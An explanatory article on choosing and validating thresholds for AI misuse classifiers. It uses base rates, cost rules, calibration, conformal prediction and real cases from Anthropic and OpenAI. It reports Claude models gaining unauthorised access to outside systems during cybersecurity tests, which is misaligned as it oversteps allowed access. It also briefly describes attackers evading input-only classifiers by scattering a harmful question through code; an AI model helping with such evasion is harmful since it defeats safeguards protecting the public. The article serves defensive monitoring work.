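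Human reviewers make errors too. If they wrongly mark 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations as harmful, a sample of 30,000 will produce about 30 false cases alongside three real ones, and the estimated base rate will be eleven times too high. Reviewing those 33 cases again would remove most of the false ones with little extra work, but it would not recover harmful conversations that the first reviewer marked harmless.

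Sampling more heavily from conversations with high scores reduces the work. The operator divides the traffic into bands by score, reads a larger share of the high band, and then weights each finding by how many conversations it represents. Here is an invented example with a million conversations:

| Score band | Conversations | Read | Harmful ones found | Weight | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
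| High | 10,000 | 2,000 | 18 | 5 | 90 |
| Middle | 90,000 | 9,000 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Low | 900,000 | 9,000 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 19 | | 100 |

The reviewers read one in five conversations in the high band, so each harmful one they found there counts as five. The estimated base rate is 100 per million, or 0.01%. Without weighting, the estimate would be 19 / 20,000, or 0.095%, which is nearly ten times too high. A simple random sample of the same size would have contained about two harmful conversations.

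Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low band. Finding no harmful conversations among 9,000 is compatible with a rate of up to about 1 in 3,000, which would mean 300 harmful conversations in that band. If the classifier flags only the high band, its PPV is fairly well established at about 0.9%, but its sensitivity might be 90% or as low as 22%. Reading more conversations from the high band would add almost no information about sensitivity.

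The method also needs a score for every conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one possible source. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction telling the model to assess the conversation's safety. The model's output includes whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, a one-sentence explanation and a priority score for human review. An operator could use that score to divide conversations into bands, as long as reviewers still read some conversations in the lowest band.

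### What reading only the flags leaves out

Many operators send only flagged items to reviewers. This measures the PPV directly but leaves the sensitivity unknown, because nobody reads the missed cases. In the running example, a team that read all 10,089 flagged conversations would find 90 harmful ones whether the classifier had missed 10 others or 910. The sensitivity would be 90% and the base rate 0.01% in the first case, but 9% and 0.1% in the second. Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. If only patients who test positive get the definitive examination, the test's sensitivity appears to be 100%.

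Anthropic missed a case in this way when it searched its own records for incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, identified three incidents, and disclosed them in July 2026. The scan relied on an AI agent's search, which overlooked a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic came across these in August while assembling material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident among them, which a closer reading of the original 141,000 could not have revealed.

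Adding a new kind of detector can give some idea of how much an existing one misses. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent the US child-protection centre 12,614 reports based on hash matching and another 2,018 based on a classifier for abuse images without a known hash. Hash matching alone would not have counted those images. Even together, the two counts give only a minimum, since the classifier must miss some images too.

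Comparing one classifier with another has the same limitation. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at an FPR of 1%. These are sensitivities only if the stronger classifier's verdicts are correct and complete. A harmful conversation that both systems miss doesn't affect the 78%. Zhang and colleagues also say that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, which is some reason to expect that the stronger classifier misses some harmful conversations.

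A method that ecologists use to count animals can also roughly estimate how many harmful conversations two detectors both miss. Suppose reviewers confirm 60 harmful conversations flagged by detector A and 50 flagged by detector B, with 30 on both lists. B caught half of the conversations that A found. If B catches half of all harmful conversations, there are about 100 in total. A and B together found 80, so both missed about 20. The calculation assumes that the detectors' misses are independent. In practice, well-disguised requests may get past both, which would make the true total higher than the estimate.

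### The scan of contractor chats

Anthropic has had to estimate after the fact how much misuse occurred on the platforms where contractors converse with its models and rate the answers, because its biological-weapons classifiers did not run there from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to figures from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* and Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*. An internal setting had turned off both blocking and logging, so the company had no flags to review.

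It therefore instructed another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to flag harmful biological content in everything the contractors and other users of these platforms had written in that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same platforms | 757 |
| Red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave | 378 |
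| Everything else | 62 |

Staff read all 62 remaining transcripts and 30 randomly chosen transcripts from red-teaming. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information had both legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

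Almost 95% of the flags came from Anthropic's teams or red-teaming. Many of them may have been right about the content, since testing a model for dangerous biology requires asking about it, but they are little help in estimating how many people wanted to cause harm. The flag rate is also hard to calculate. Dividing 1,197 flagged transcripts by 133 million exchanges gives 9 per million, but the units don't match because a transcript can contain many exchanges.

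Staff read all 62 transcripts and found no misuse, so the only doubt about those transcripts is whether staff judged them correctly. If the 62 are treated as a sample of what such a scan would flag in similar traffic, the true share of misuse could still be as high as about 4.7%, at 95% confidence. The red-teaming transcripts leave more room for doubt. If the 30 came from the 378 flagged ones, finding no misuse among them is compatible with as many as 34 cases in the full group. According to The Next Web, a footnote in the report says that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of Anthropic's vendors, and a red-teaming role would have provided the access. Someone in that role would also have had an ordinary explanation for asking dangerous questions.

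The scan's sensitivity matters just as much. Suppose the 133 million exchanges included five transcripts of real misuse. If Claude Sonnet 5 had a 50% chance of flagging each one independently, it would have missed all five only 3% of the time. If the users had disguised their requests and reduced that chance to 10%, it would have missed all five 59% of the time. Disguise is a realistic concern because the scan covered only what people wrote, not the model's answers. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who got past input-only classifiers by scattering a harmful question through harmless-looking code and having the model reassemble it. The scan is therefore good evidence that open misuse was rare among the contractors, but much weaker evidence about a few skilled people who were trying to hide it.

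### Why the base rate moves

A base rate applies to a particular group of users at a particular time. According to the system card, Anthropic initially offered Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted partners who defend critical software. The public received Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model and additional safeguards. If vetting lowers the base rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, the PPV of the classifier in the running example falls from 0.9% to 0.09%. It may fall further, because people who defend software discuss attacks as part of their work and probably set off more false flags. Vetting can also be weaker than it appears. Outside vendors screened the contractors in Anthropic's scan, and Clubic reports that many of those vendors couldn't have stopped even a low-level malicious actor.

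Attack campaigns raise the base rate, sometimes within days. An automated campaign can send thousands of harmful requests from a small number of accounts. Zhang and colleagues describe an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations, and the model did most of the work on its own. Anthropic's (2026) threat intelligence report, which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes how AI lets attackers work faster and against more targets with fewer resources.

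Suppose such a campaign adds 5,000 harmful conversations to the million in the running example. The base rate rises from 0.01% to 0.51%, and the PPV rises from 0.9% to 31% although the classifier hasn't changed. The flag rate rises much less, from 1.01% to 1.45%. A wave of harmless questions that resemble attacks could produce the same increase, so an operator can't be sure of the cause. Once the operator closes the attackers' accounts, the PPV falls back to 0.9%, so a figure measured during the campaign would greatly overstate the share of later flags that are correct.

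A single customer can have a similar effect, especially a business that sends traffic from thousands of its own users. The developer Simon Willison quotes an Anthropic estimate for a safeguard, since withdrawn, that would have altered Claude's answers to some questions about AI research. The company expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, the safeguard would have affected at least 30% of their requests.

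Harmful requests may be just as concentrated. Suppose one business customer sends 10,000 of the million conversations in the running example, including 80 of the 100 harmful ones. The base rate for that customer is 0.8%, and 42% of the flags are right. For everyone else the base rate is 0.002% and 0.18% of the flags are right, so the overall PPV of 0.9% describes neither group. If the operator closes that customer's account, it removes four-fifths of the harmful conversations, and the remaining flags are a fifth as likely to be right as the average flag was before.

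## Where should the threshold be set, and what should a flag set off?

A flag from the classifier in the running example is right 0.9% of the time. Whether that is accurate enough depends on what the flag sets off. To choose a threshold, an operator has to compare the harm of acting on a wrong flag with the harm of leaving a dangerous conversation alone.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a conversation has the target condition. C_FP is the cost of a false alarm and C_FN is the cost of a miss, each counted as the loss compared with the right decision. If the operator acts, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, because acting is a mistake only when the condition is absent. If the operator does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is at least as good when:

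(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

Collecting the terms that contain p gives the rule:

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should act at a probability of at least 1 / 1,000, or 0.1%. The cutoff is 50% if the two are equally bad, and 90% if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss. Only the ratio matters, so the operator doesn't need to put a monetary value on either error and only has to decide how many false alarms avoiding one miss is worth.

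C_FN should include only the harm that the action would prevent. If half of the people who are refused rephrase their request and succeed, the refusal prevents half the harm it seems to, and the cutoff in the first example rises from 0.1% to 0.2%.

### The same rule on the ROC curve

Lowering a threshold adds flags, and the cost rule applies to those added flags rather than to the average flag. The table shows four possible thresholds for the running example's million conversations, 100 of which are harmful. The medium threshold is the one used so far, and the other rows are invented. Each miss costs 999 and each false alarm costs 1.

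| Threshold | Sensitivity | FPR | Misses | False flags | Total cost | PPV | Share of added flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 50% | 0.01% | 50 | 100 | 50,050 | 33% | |
| High | 80% | 0.5% | 20 | 5,000 | 24,980 | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Medium | 90% | 1% | 10 | 9,999 | 19,989 | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Low | 95% | 3% | 5 | 29,997 | 34,992 | 0.3% | 0.025% |

The medium threshold is the best choice. Moving from medium to low adds roughly 20,000 flags, of which only 5 are right. That is about 0.025%, well below the 0.1% cutoff. An operator who looked only at the positive predictive value (PPV) might still think the low threshold acceptable, because its PPV across all flags is 0.3%.

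On the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate (FPR), lowering the threshold moves the operator up and to the right. The move pays for itself as long as:

gain in sensitivity / rise in FPR ≥ (C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − base rate) / base rate

The left side is the slope of the curve. The right side is 9,999 / 999, or about 10, so each extra percentage point of FPR has to add at least 10 points of sensitivity. Moving from the high threshold to the medium one adds 20 points of sensitivity per point of FPR, while moving from medium to low adds only 2.5. The best threshold is where the slope drops to the required value. If the base rate fell to 1 in 100,000, the required slope would be about 100, and the very high threshold would become the best of the four.

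### Turning scores into probabilities

The cost rule works only if p is a real probability, so the scores have to be calibrated: a score of 0.001 has to mean a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm. Many classifiers learn from data in which harmful examples are far more common than in live traffic, so their scores come out much too high. If only the base rate differs, the operator can correct the odds:

new odds = old odds × (odds of harm in live traffic / odds of harm in the training data)

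If a classifier is well calibrated on data that is half harmful, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that an item is harmful. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the corrected odds are 9 to 9,999, a probability of 0.09%. That is just below the 0.1% cutoff, which corresponds to an original score of about 0.909.

For a linear probe, the correction subtracts 9.2 from z, the number that the probe converts into a score. The operator can instead leave the scores unchanged and raise the threshold on z by 9.2. Each further tenfold drop in the base rate raises the threshold by another 2.3.

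The correction assumes that harmful conversations look the same in live traffic as in the training data, and that harmless ones do too. It can't repair scores for a kind of harmless conversation that the training data lacked. If an operator acts on a streaming classifier's highest score in an exchange, that score also has to be calibrated. Anthropic's probe, for example, scores every token and passes the exchange to the larger classifier at the first score above the threshold, so whether an exchange is passed on depends on the highest of perhaps hundreds of scores. Even if each score were calibrated for its own token, the highest would not be a calibrated probability for the whole exchange.

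### When nobody can price a miss

Few people would put a number on the harm of missing a request for help with a biological weapon. Operators can instead set a target for one quantity in advance and choose the threshold that meets it.

One option is to limit the FPR to, say, 0.1% and look for the highest sensitivity within that limit. With 100,000 harmless conversations sorted by score, the operator sets the threshold just above the 101st highest score, so that 100 of them raise a flag. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who proved in 1933 that ranking cases by their likelihood ratio gives the highest possible sensitivity for any such limit. The limit protects ordinary users, and setting the threshold requires only harmless examples, which are plentiful. But this approach ignores the base rate, so the same limit gives a much lower PPV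 where harmful conversations are rarer.

The operator can instead set a minimum sensitivity. This means sorting known harmful examples by score, setting the threshold to flag, for example, 95% of them, and accepting whatever FPR results. This makes sense when a later check will remove most of the false alarms. But real cases are scarce, so most examples come from people paid to attack the system, and a threshold that catches 95% of their attempts may catch a smaller share of real ones.

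Reviewers' capacity usually limits how many conversations can be flagged. If ten reviewers can each read 200 conversations a day and the service handles a million, the flag rate can't exceed 0.2%. The simplest method is to review the 2,000 highest-scoring conversations each day, but the threshold then moves with the traffic. During an attack campaign, thousands of high-scoring conversations push it up, and reviewers no longer see some conversations they would have read on a quiet day. A fixed threshold avoids this but lets a queue build up. With a better classifier, the same reviewers can cover more traffic. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) describes the 48% drop in flagged images as a saving in reviewers' work, but a team could also spend that time on images that score slightly lower.

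Each of these rules still implies a judgment about how many false flags are acceptable to catch one more harmful conversation. In the example, an operator who sets an FPR budget of 1% accepts about 500 extra false flags for each additional harmful conversation caught by moving from the high threshold to the medium one. The operator also declines to move to the low threshold, which would add about 4,000 false flags for each additional harmful conversation caught. The budget therefore makes sense only if missing a harmful conversation is as bad as somewhere between 500 and 4,000 false flags. Working out this range is a useful check on a budget that someone chose because it was a round number.

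### How Anthropic set its weapons classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues describe how Anthropic set thresholds for a two-stage cascade that preceded the production system, aiming for high sensitivity at the first stage and a limit on flags at the second. The first classifier only determines what reaches the second, and Anthropic chose a threshold that flagged the "vast majority" of examples from internal red-teaming. The second classifier determines whether to refuse. Anthropic set its threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT, if it ran alone.

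The 0.1% limit on the flag rate also limits the false positive rate (FPR). A useful classifier flags harmful conversations more often than harmless ones, so its FPR on WildChat can't be higher than its overall flag rate. Anthropic didn't need to label the conversations to enforce this limit.

The two stages have different settings because their errors have different consequences. If the first classifier misses a harmful exchange, that exchange never reaches the second. If it wrongly flags a harmless one, the only consequence is a run of the second classifier, which uses about three times as much compute as the first. Roughly 10% of traffic went on to the second stage, and the first stage accounted for about 77% of the cascade's compute. Sending on another 1% of all traffic would therefore have raised total compute by only about 2%. A wrong flag at the second stage refuses a legitimate request,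 so there is much more reason to be strict about flagging there.

Refusal rates on live traffic did not exactly match those on WildChat. Anthropic set two earlier systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and they refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. If Anthropic was willing to refuse 0.1% of live queries, it could have lowered the second system's threshold. Using the same WildChat limit for each system still made it easier to compare their resistance to attacks, since none could look stronger just by refusing more of the WildChat conversations.

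### A threshold for each action

One classifier can trigger several actions, and mistakes in each can do different amounts of harm. In this invented example, wrongly showing a helpline banner counts as 1 unit of harm, and the other mistakes are scored on the same scale.

| Action | Cost of acting wrongly | Cost of wrongly not acting | Lowest probability that justifies the action |
|---|---|---|---|
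| Helpline banner | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Human review | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Account suspension | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Report to police | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |

A conversation with a 3% probability of real danger would justify a banner and a review, but not a suspension or a report. The review can provide the evidence needed for stronger action. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the real cases at this score and wrongly confirm 2% of the others. Their confirmation multiplies the odds of real danger by 45, which raises the probability from 3% to 58%. That is enough for a suspension in this example, but a report would need further investigation.

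OpenAI's procedure for violence follows this pattern. After the first human review, OpenAI investigates a limited subset of cases more deeply, using structured criteria for the level of risk. It contacts the police about only some of those cases.

A more severe action doesn't always need a higher cutoff. If a report to the police could prevent a death and a suspension could not, the harm from failing to make a warranted report might be set at 100,000 instead of 1,000. The cutoff for a report would then fall from 90% to about 8%, well below the cutoff for a suspension.

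Operators can also lower a cutoff by making mistaken flags less harmful. When a request to certain GPT-5.6 models looks risky, OpenAI runs an additional automated check, and the answer continues after a delay if the request passes. The user can retry with a faster, less capable model, and OpenAI says the notice alone doesn't mean it has found a violation. Such a delay is acceptable at a much lower PPV than a refusal. Appeals similarly make bans acceptable at a lower PPV, if they are quick and wrongly banned users know about them.

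### The Tumbler Ridge decision

In the Tumbler Ridge case, the threshold that mattered most was the one human reviewers used to decide whether to tell the police. OpenAI's software flagged the future attacker's account in June 2025, and reviewers banned it but did not report it. More than seven months later, the attacker killed eight people, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* (2026). A more sensitive classifier would have changed nothing, because the account had already reached the reviewers.

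Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*, relaying Wall Street Journal reporting, describes an internal debate in which some employees urged OpenAI to notify the Canadian authorities and leaders decided against it. The company said that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress of involving the police unnecessarily, which are the two sides of the cost rule, stated without numbers.

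OpenAI has since lowered this threshold. In her letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary explains that the revised criteria allow for the possibility that a user may pose an imminent risk without ever mentioning the target, means and timing of an attack. She also committed the company to reviewing its automated systems' thresholds periodically.

The ban was less effective than it appeared because the attacker had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after police released the attacker's name. Reuters' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026) reports that the company promised to get better at detecting repeat violators. Better detection would make bans more effective, but even a perfect ban would only keep a person off ChatGPT.

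Looser criteria will also produce more mistaken reports. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, makes this objection in CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026). He points to parents who came under suspicion after photographing their child in the bath, and to innocent people who struggled to get their names off no-fly lists. Suppose a company bans 5,000 accounts a year for violent content and two of their owners go on to attack someone. If it reported all 5,000, only 0.04% of the reports would concern a future attacker. Under the cost rule, reporting everyone would be right only if missing an attacker were about 2,500 times as bad as making a needless report. Some people would give eight lives that much weight, but a police visit can go badly, and 4,998 needless reports would take officers away from other cases.

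People also disagree about who should set the threshold. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called for a national minimum. He told reporters that companies can't be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds, especially when they face no apparent consequences for missing them. A common standard would stop companies from saving money by reporting less, but someone would still have to decide what the threshold should be.

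There is little evidence about the new threshold. OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company did not break them down by outcome or give a figure for an earlier quarter. Outsiders therefore cannot estimate the PPV of a referral or tell how much difference the looser criteria made. The original decision may become easier to judge because OpenAI has lost a bid to keep the attacker's chat logs secret (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*).

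### Counting flags per account

Many operators respond more strongly to repeated flags. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when it detects that someone is fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if ChatGPT ends several. This kind of rule assumes that innocent users are rarely flagged several times.

Heavy users can collect false flags by chance. At an FPR of 0.05%, a user with 1,000 innocent conversations has a 39% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.9995^1,000) if errors are independent. Requiring more flags before acting quickly reduces the risk, as the middle column below shows for a million such users.

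The last column keeps the average FPR at 0.05% but concentrates the errors. One percent of users, perhaps biologists or security researchers, have an FPR of 3%, and everyone else has an FPR of about 0.02%.

| False flags needed for action | Innocent users affected if errors are independent | Innocent users affected if errors are concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 393,500 | 191,000 |
| 3 | 14,400 | 11,200 |
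| 5 | 170 | 10,000 |

A five-flag rule affects almost nobody if errors are independent, but it affects essentially all 10,000 specialists if errors are concentrated on them, because each receives about 30 false flags. Requiring ten flags would hardly help them. Repeated flags are strong evidence only when each could have been wrong for a different reason. If a classifier reacts to the vocabulary of someone's job, a tenth flag adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

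Rules that count flags should therefore consider how much a person uses the service and whether the flags have a common cause. Counting only the flags within a recent time window helps keep a heavy user's old flags from adding up. OpenAI runs additional checks on GPT-5.6 and can extend them to every request from an account, whatever the subject, after a high volume of recent requests that its systems consider risky in cybersecurity or biology. These wider checks end when recent activity no longer meets the criteria, but new activity that looks risky prolongs them. A specialist whose ordinary work sets off the classifier could therefore face these temporary checks for as long as they do that work.

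It also matters whether flags are counted per user or per organisation. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page for developers, warns that the company may temporarily cut off a business customer's access to certain models when suspicious activity exceeds set thresholds. If the business gives each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI can cut off only the individual user instead, after human review and warnings. At an FPR of 0.05%, an organisation with 1,000 innocent users, each with 1,000 conversations, would collect about 500 false flags, an average of half a flag per user. A fixed limit that is sensible for one person would shut out a large customer that has done nothing wrong.

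Before a severe action, someone should look at what the flags have in common. Five flags could come from five virology lectures or from five attempts to get around a refusal, and these cases need different responses.

### How low a PPV can catastrophic harm justify?

If a miss could contribute to thousands of deaths, the cost rule can justify refusing requests that are almost certainly innocent. It may be worth frustrating a thousand biologists to stop one person who is building a weapon. Anthropic accepted this kind of tradeoff when it launched Claude Fable 5 with deliberately broad safeguards.

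The argument depends heavily on the chance that answering a harmful request leads to an attack that a refusal would have prevented, and nobody knows that chance well. Suppose it is 1 in 100,000 and an attack does as much harm as 100 million wrongful refusals. The expected harm of a miss then equals that of 1,000 wrongful refusals, and the cutoff is about 0.1%. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the cutoff falls to 0.001%. In the running example, even unflagged conversations are slightly more likely than that to be harmful, at about 1 in 99,000, so an operator following the rule would refuse everything. A reasonable person could find either chance plausible, so the size of the catastrophe can't determine a threshold without some estimate of how much a refusal reduces the risk.

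Operators sometimes act without waiting for a flag. OpenAI plans to withhold practical information about weapons and security systems from teenagers, even if their chats show no violent intent. ChatGPT will also give all users less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking. Constantin reports that adults whom the company's age prediction wrongly treats as teenagers can confirm their age, which makes that mistake less harmful. A historian of mass violence has no equivalent way to get the withheld detail.

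Broad refusals also do more harm than a count of false alarms would show. A novelist can usually rephrase a question after one refusal, but a vaccine researcher who meets refusals every day may give up on the tool and on work that would reduce the danger. Some users will move to a model with weaker safeguards, where the first operator can no longer detect misuse. Reports to the police carry a similar risk, because people frightened by their own violent thoughts may stop mentioning them, and the service then can't direct these people to help.

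Too many flags can reduce the number of dangerous conversations that reviewers find. Axelsson's worry that security officers learn to ignore alarms also applies to people who read flagged chats. At the medium threshold in the example, reviewers face 10,089 flagged conversations, of which 90, fewer than 1 in 100, are harmful. At the high threshold they face about half as many flagged conversations, of which 80 are harmful. If they recognise 95% of the harmful conversations at the high threshold, they find 76. To find more at the medium threshold, they have to recognise more than 84% while reading twice as much. If tiredness or habit lowers their rate to 80%, they find only 72, and the service is less safe than it would be at the high threshold.

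## How can a threshold be validated?

The running example took the classifier's error rates as given, but a real operator has to measure them. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a guide to testing AI models, warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it, and the same applies to a threshold. The operator first decides what counts as a correct flag, then chooses the threshold on one set of examples and tests it on another. Next, it runs the classifier on live traffic without acting on the flags. Once it starts acting on them, it keeps checking samples.

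### Deciding what counts as a correct flag

A false positive rate (FPR) can't be interpreted until the operator has fixed the target condition. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests just outside the dangerous area, and it made this "safety margin" larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. The margin contains harmless requests and low-risk dual-use ones. Suppose that of 1,000 flagged requests, 100 are dangerous, 300 are low-risk dual-use and 600 are harmless. The positive predictive value (PPV) is 10% if the target is dangerous requests only, and 40% if it also includes low-risk dual-use requests. An operator who defines the target after seeing the results can choose the definition that gives the higher PPV.

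The action that a flag triggers also determines the unit of measurement and the pass mark. An operator might require a false positive rate below 0.1% per conversation for refusals, with 95% confidence, but it would need a limit per user for suspensions.

### Why the test needs fresh examples

Suppose an operator scores 1,000 harmless conversations and sets the threshold just above the highest score. The classifier then makes no false flags on those conversations, but only because the operator chose the threshold to exclude them. A new harmless conversation from the same traffic has a 1 in 1,001 chance of scoring higher than all 1,000, so the expected false positive rate is about 0.1%.

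The more options an operator tries, the more misleading the best result becomes. An operator might test 20 versions of a classifier, each with a true FPR of 0.5%. On 1,000 harmless conversations, each version should make about five false flags. If their errors are independent, there is a 56% chance that at least one version makes no more than one false flag, a measured FPR of 0.1% or less. The operator would pick that version, and its FPR on new conversations would be at least five times what the test suggested.

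A separate test set removes this bias, provided that nobody uses it to make choices. If the operator sees a poor result, adjusts the threshold and tests again on the same examples, those examples have become part of the threshold-setting set. Near-copies split between the two sets cause the same problem, so all conversations from one user should go into the same set.

### How many harmless examples a test needs

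If the true FPR were 0.1%, a classifier would have a 0.999^n chance of making no false flags on n independent harmless examples. To claim with 95% confidence that the FPR is lower, the operator needs this chance to be at most 5%:

0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2

The test therefore takes 2,995 harmless examples with no false flags. As a rule of thumb, n examples without an error show that the error rate is below about 3/n. For half its flags to be right, the classifier in the running example needs an FPR of roughly 0.01%. Showing that the FPR is below that level takes about 30,000 harmless examples with no false flags.

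One false flag raises the number of examples required for 0.1% from 2,995 to about 4,740, and five raise it to about 10,500. The operator should fix the number of examples before testing, because adding more until the result passes makes a pass by chance too likely.

A small test will also reject many good classifiers. If a classifier's true FPR is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of passing a test of 2,995 examples, which allows no false flags. A test of 20,000 examples allows up to 12, and the same classifier would pass it about 79% of the time.

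These figures assume independent examples. If 3,000 messages come from 300 people and a false flag on one message usually means false flags on that person's others, the test provides little more information than 300 independent examples would. Finding no false flags would then show only that the FPR is below about 1%.

When a test produces false flags, an exact binomial interval, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval, gives the range of FPRs compatible with the result. If a classifier makes 3 false flags on 10,000 harmless conversations, its measured FPR is 0.03%.

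- The upper limit is the FPR at which 3 or fewer false flags would have only a 2.5% chance. Here it is 0.088%.
- The lower limit is the FPR at which 3 or more false flags would have only a 2.5% chance. Here it is 0.006%.

The usual shortcut, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, works badly for rare events. Here it gives a lower limit below zero, and with no false flags it gives a range of zero width. The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time. It splits the 5% risk of missing the true rate between its lower and upper limits, so it is stricter than the one-sided calculation above and would require 3,688 examples without a false flag instead of 2,995.

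Even this fairly large test leaves the PPV uncertain. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a sensitivity of 90%, the interval for the FPR corresponds to a PPV of 9% to 59%.

### Why sensitivity is harder to establish

Harmless examples are easy to collect, but an operator may have only a few dozen confirmed harmful ones. If the classifier catches 45 of 50 harmful examples, its measured sensitivity is 90% and the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 78% to 97%. If it catches 9 of 10, the interval runs from 56% to 99.7%. With 1,000 harmful examples and the same measured sensitivity, the interval narrows to about 88% to 92%.

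Adding a thousand examples written by red-teamers or language models narrows the interval around the estimated sensitivity, but the classifier's sensitivity to real attacks can still lie far outside it. Reporting results for real and synthetic examples separately is better, even if only 12 examples are real.

The shortage has also led researchers to look for detectors that can be trained without harmful examples. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) learn what a language model's activations look like on safe inputs and flag inputs whose activations look unusual. One of their detectors had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.94 across six models, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for a probe that also learned from unsafe examples. Chen and colleagues still needed unsafe examples to test the detector.

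### Taking a threshold from ranked harmless scores

Conformal prediction is a way to choose a threshold that allows for the bias of choosing it on a particular set. For a target FPR of 1%, it works like this:

1. Freeze the classifier, so that nothing about its scores can change.
2. Collect harmless examples that played no part in building it, say 2,000, and score them.
3. When a new item arrives, count how many of the 2,000 scored at least as high. Add 1 and divide by 2,001. The result is the item's p-value.
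4. Flag the item if its p-value is at most 0.01.

The classifier flags an item if no more than 19 harmless examples scored at least as high, because the item's p-value is then at most 20 / 2,001, just under 1%. The threshold is therefore just above the 20th highest harmless score. A target of 0.1% would put it just above the second highest. At that target, the classifier would flag nothing if it had fewer than 999 harmless examples, because no item could have a p-value as low as 0.1%.

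The method relies on the new harmless item being exchangeable with the 2,000, meaning every ordering of the 2,001 is equally likely. The new item then has at most a 20 in 2,001 chance of ranking among the top 20. This holds for any classifier, however bad, and for any distribution of scores.

The guarantee is an average over all the sets of 2,000 examples that the operator might have drawn, so the particular threshold in use may still have an FPR above 1%. There is about a 47% chance that its true FPR is above 1%, and a 5% chance that it is above about 1.4%. An operator who wants 95% confidence that this threshold's FPR is below 1% should place it above the 13th highest score instead of the 20th.

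A p-value of 0.01 means that few harmless items score so high, but it is easily misread as a 99% chance that the item is harmful. That chance depends on the base rate, which the method does not take into account. The method also does not guarantee any level of sensitivity or an equal FPR across groups of users. An overall FPR of 1% could mean no false flags for nine-tenths of harmless traffic and a 10% FPR for the rest.

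### ConformalGuard

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested this method on 39,935 public emails, some legitimate and the rest phishing or spam. One classifier was BERT, a small language model that they trained for the task. The other two were older general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which they asked for a probability of phishing. They set conformal thresholds on 2,000 legitimate emails and ordinary thresholds on a separate validation set, then compared the two on 7,991 other emails. The target FPR was 1%.

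| Classifier | Distinct scores | Ordinary threshold: sensitivity | Ordinary threshold: FPR | Conformal threshold: sensitivity | Conformal threshold: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 99.6% | 0.8% | 99.5% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 93.8% | 4.0% | 87.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 88.7% | 1.5% | 56.4% | 0.1% |

All three conformal thresholds met the target, but with its new threshold GPT-4o missed over a third of the harmful emails it had caught before. The model gave only ten different scores, such as 0.9 and 0.95, and many emails shared each one. A threshold can only fall between two of these scores, so the FPR could be 1.5% or 0.1% but nothing in between. Two standard recalibration methods made no difference for either general-purpose model because they kept the scores in the same order.

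Finer scores raised sensitivity at the conformal threshold from 28.5% to 73.2%, while the false positive rate stayed at about 0.5%. Bista and colleagues produced these scores by letting GPT-4o's answers vary randomly and averaging three per email, which increased the number of distinct scores from 33 for a single answer to 105.

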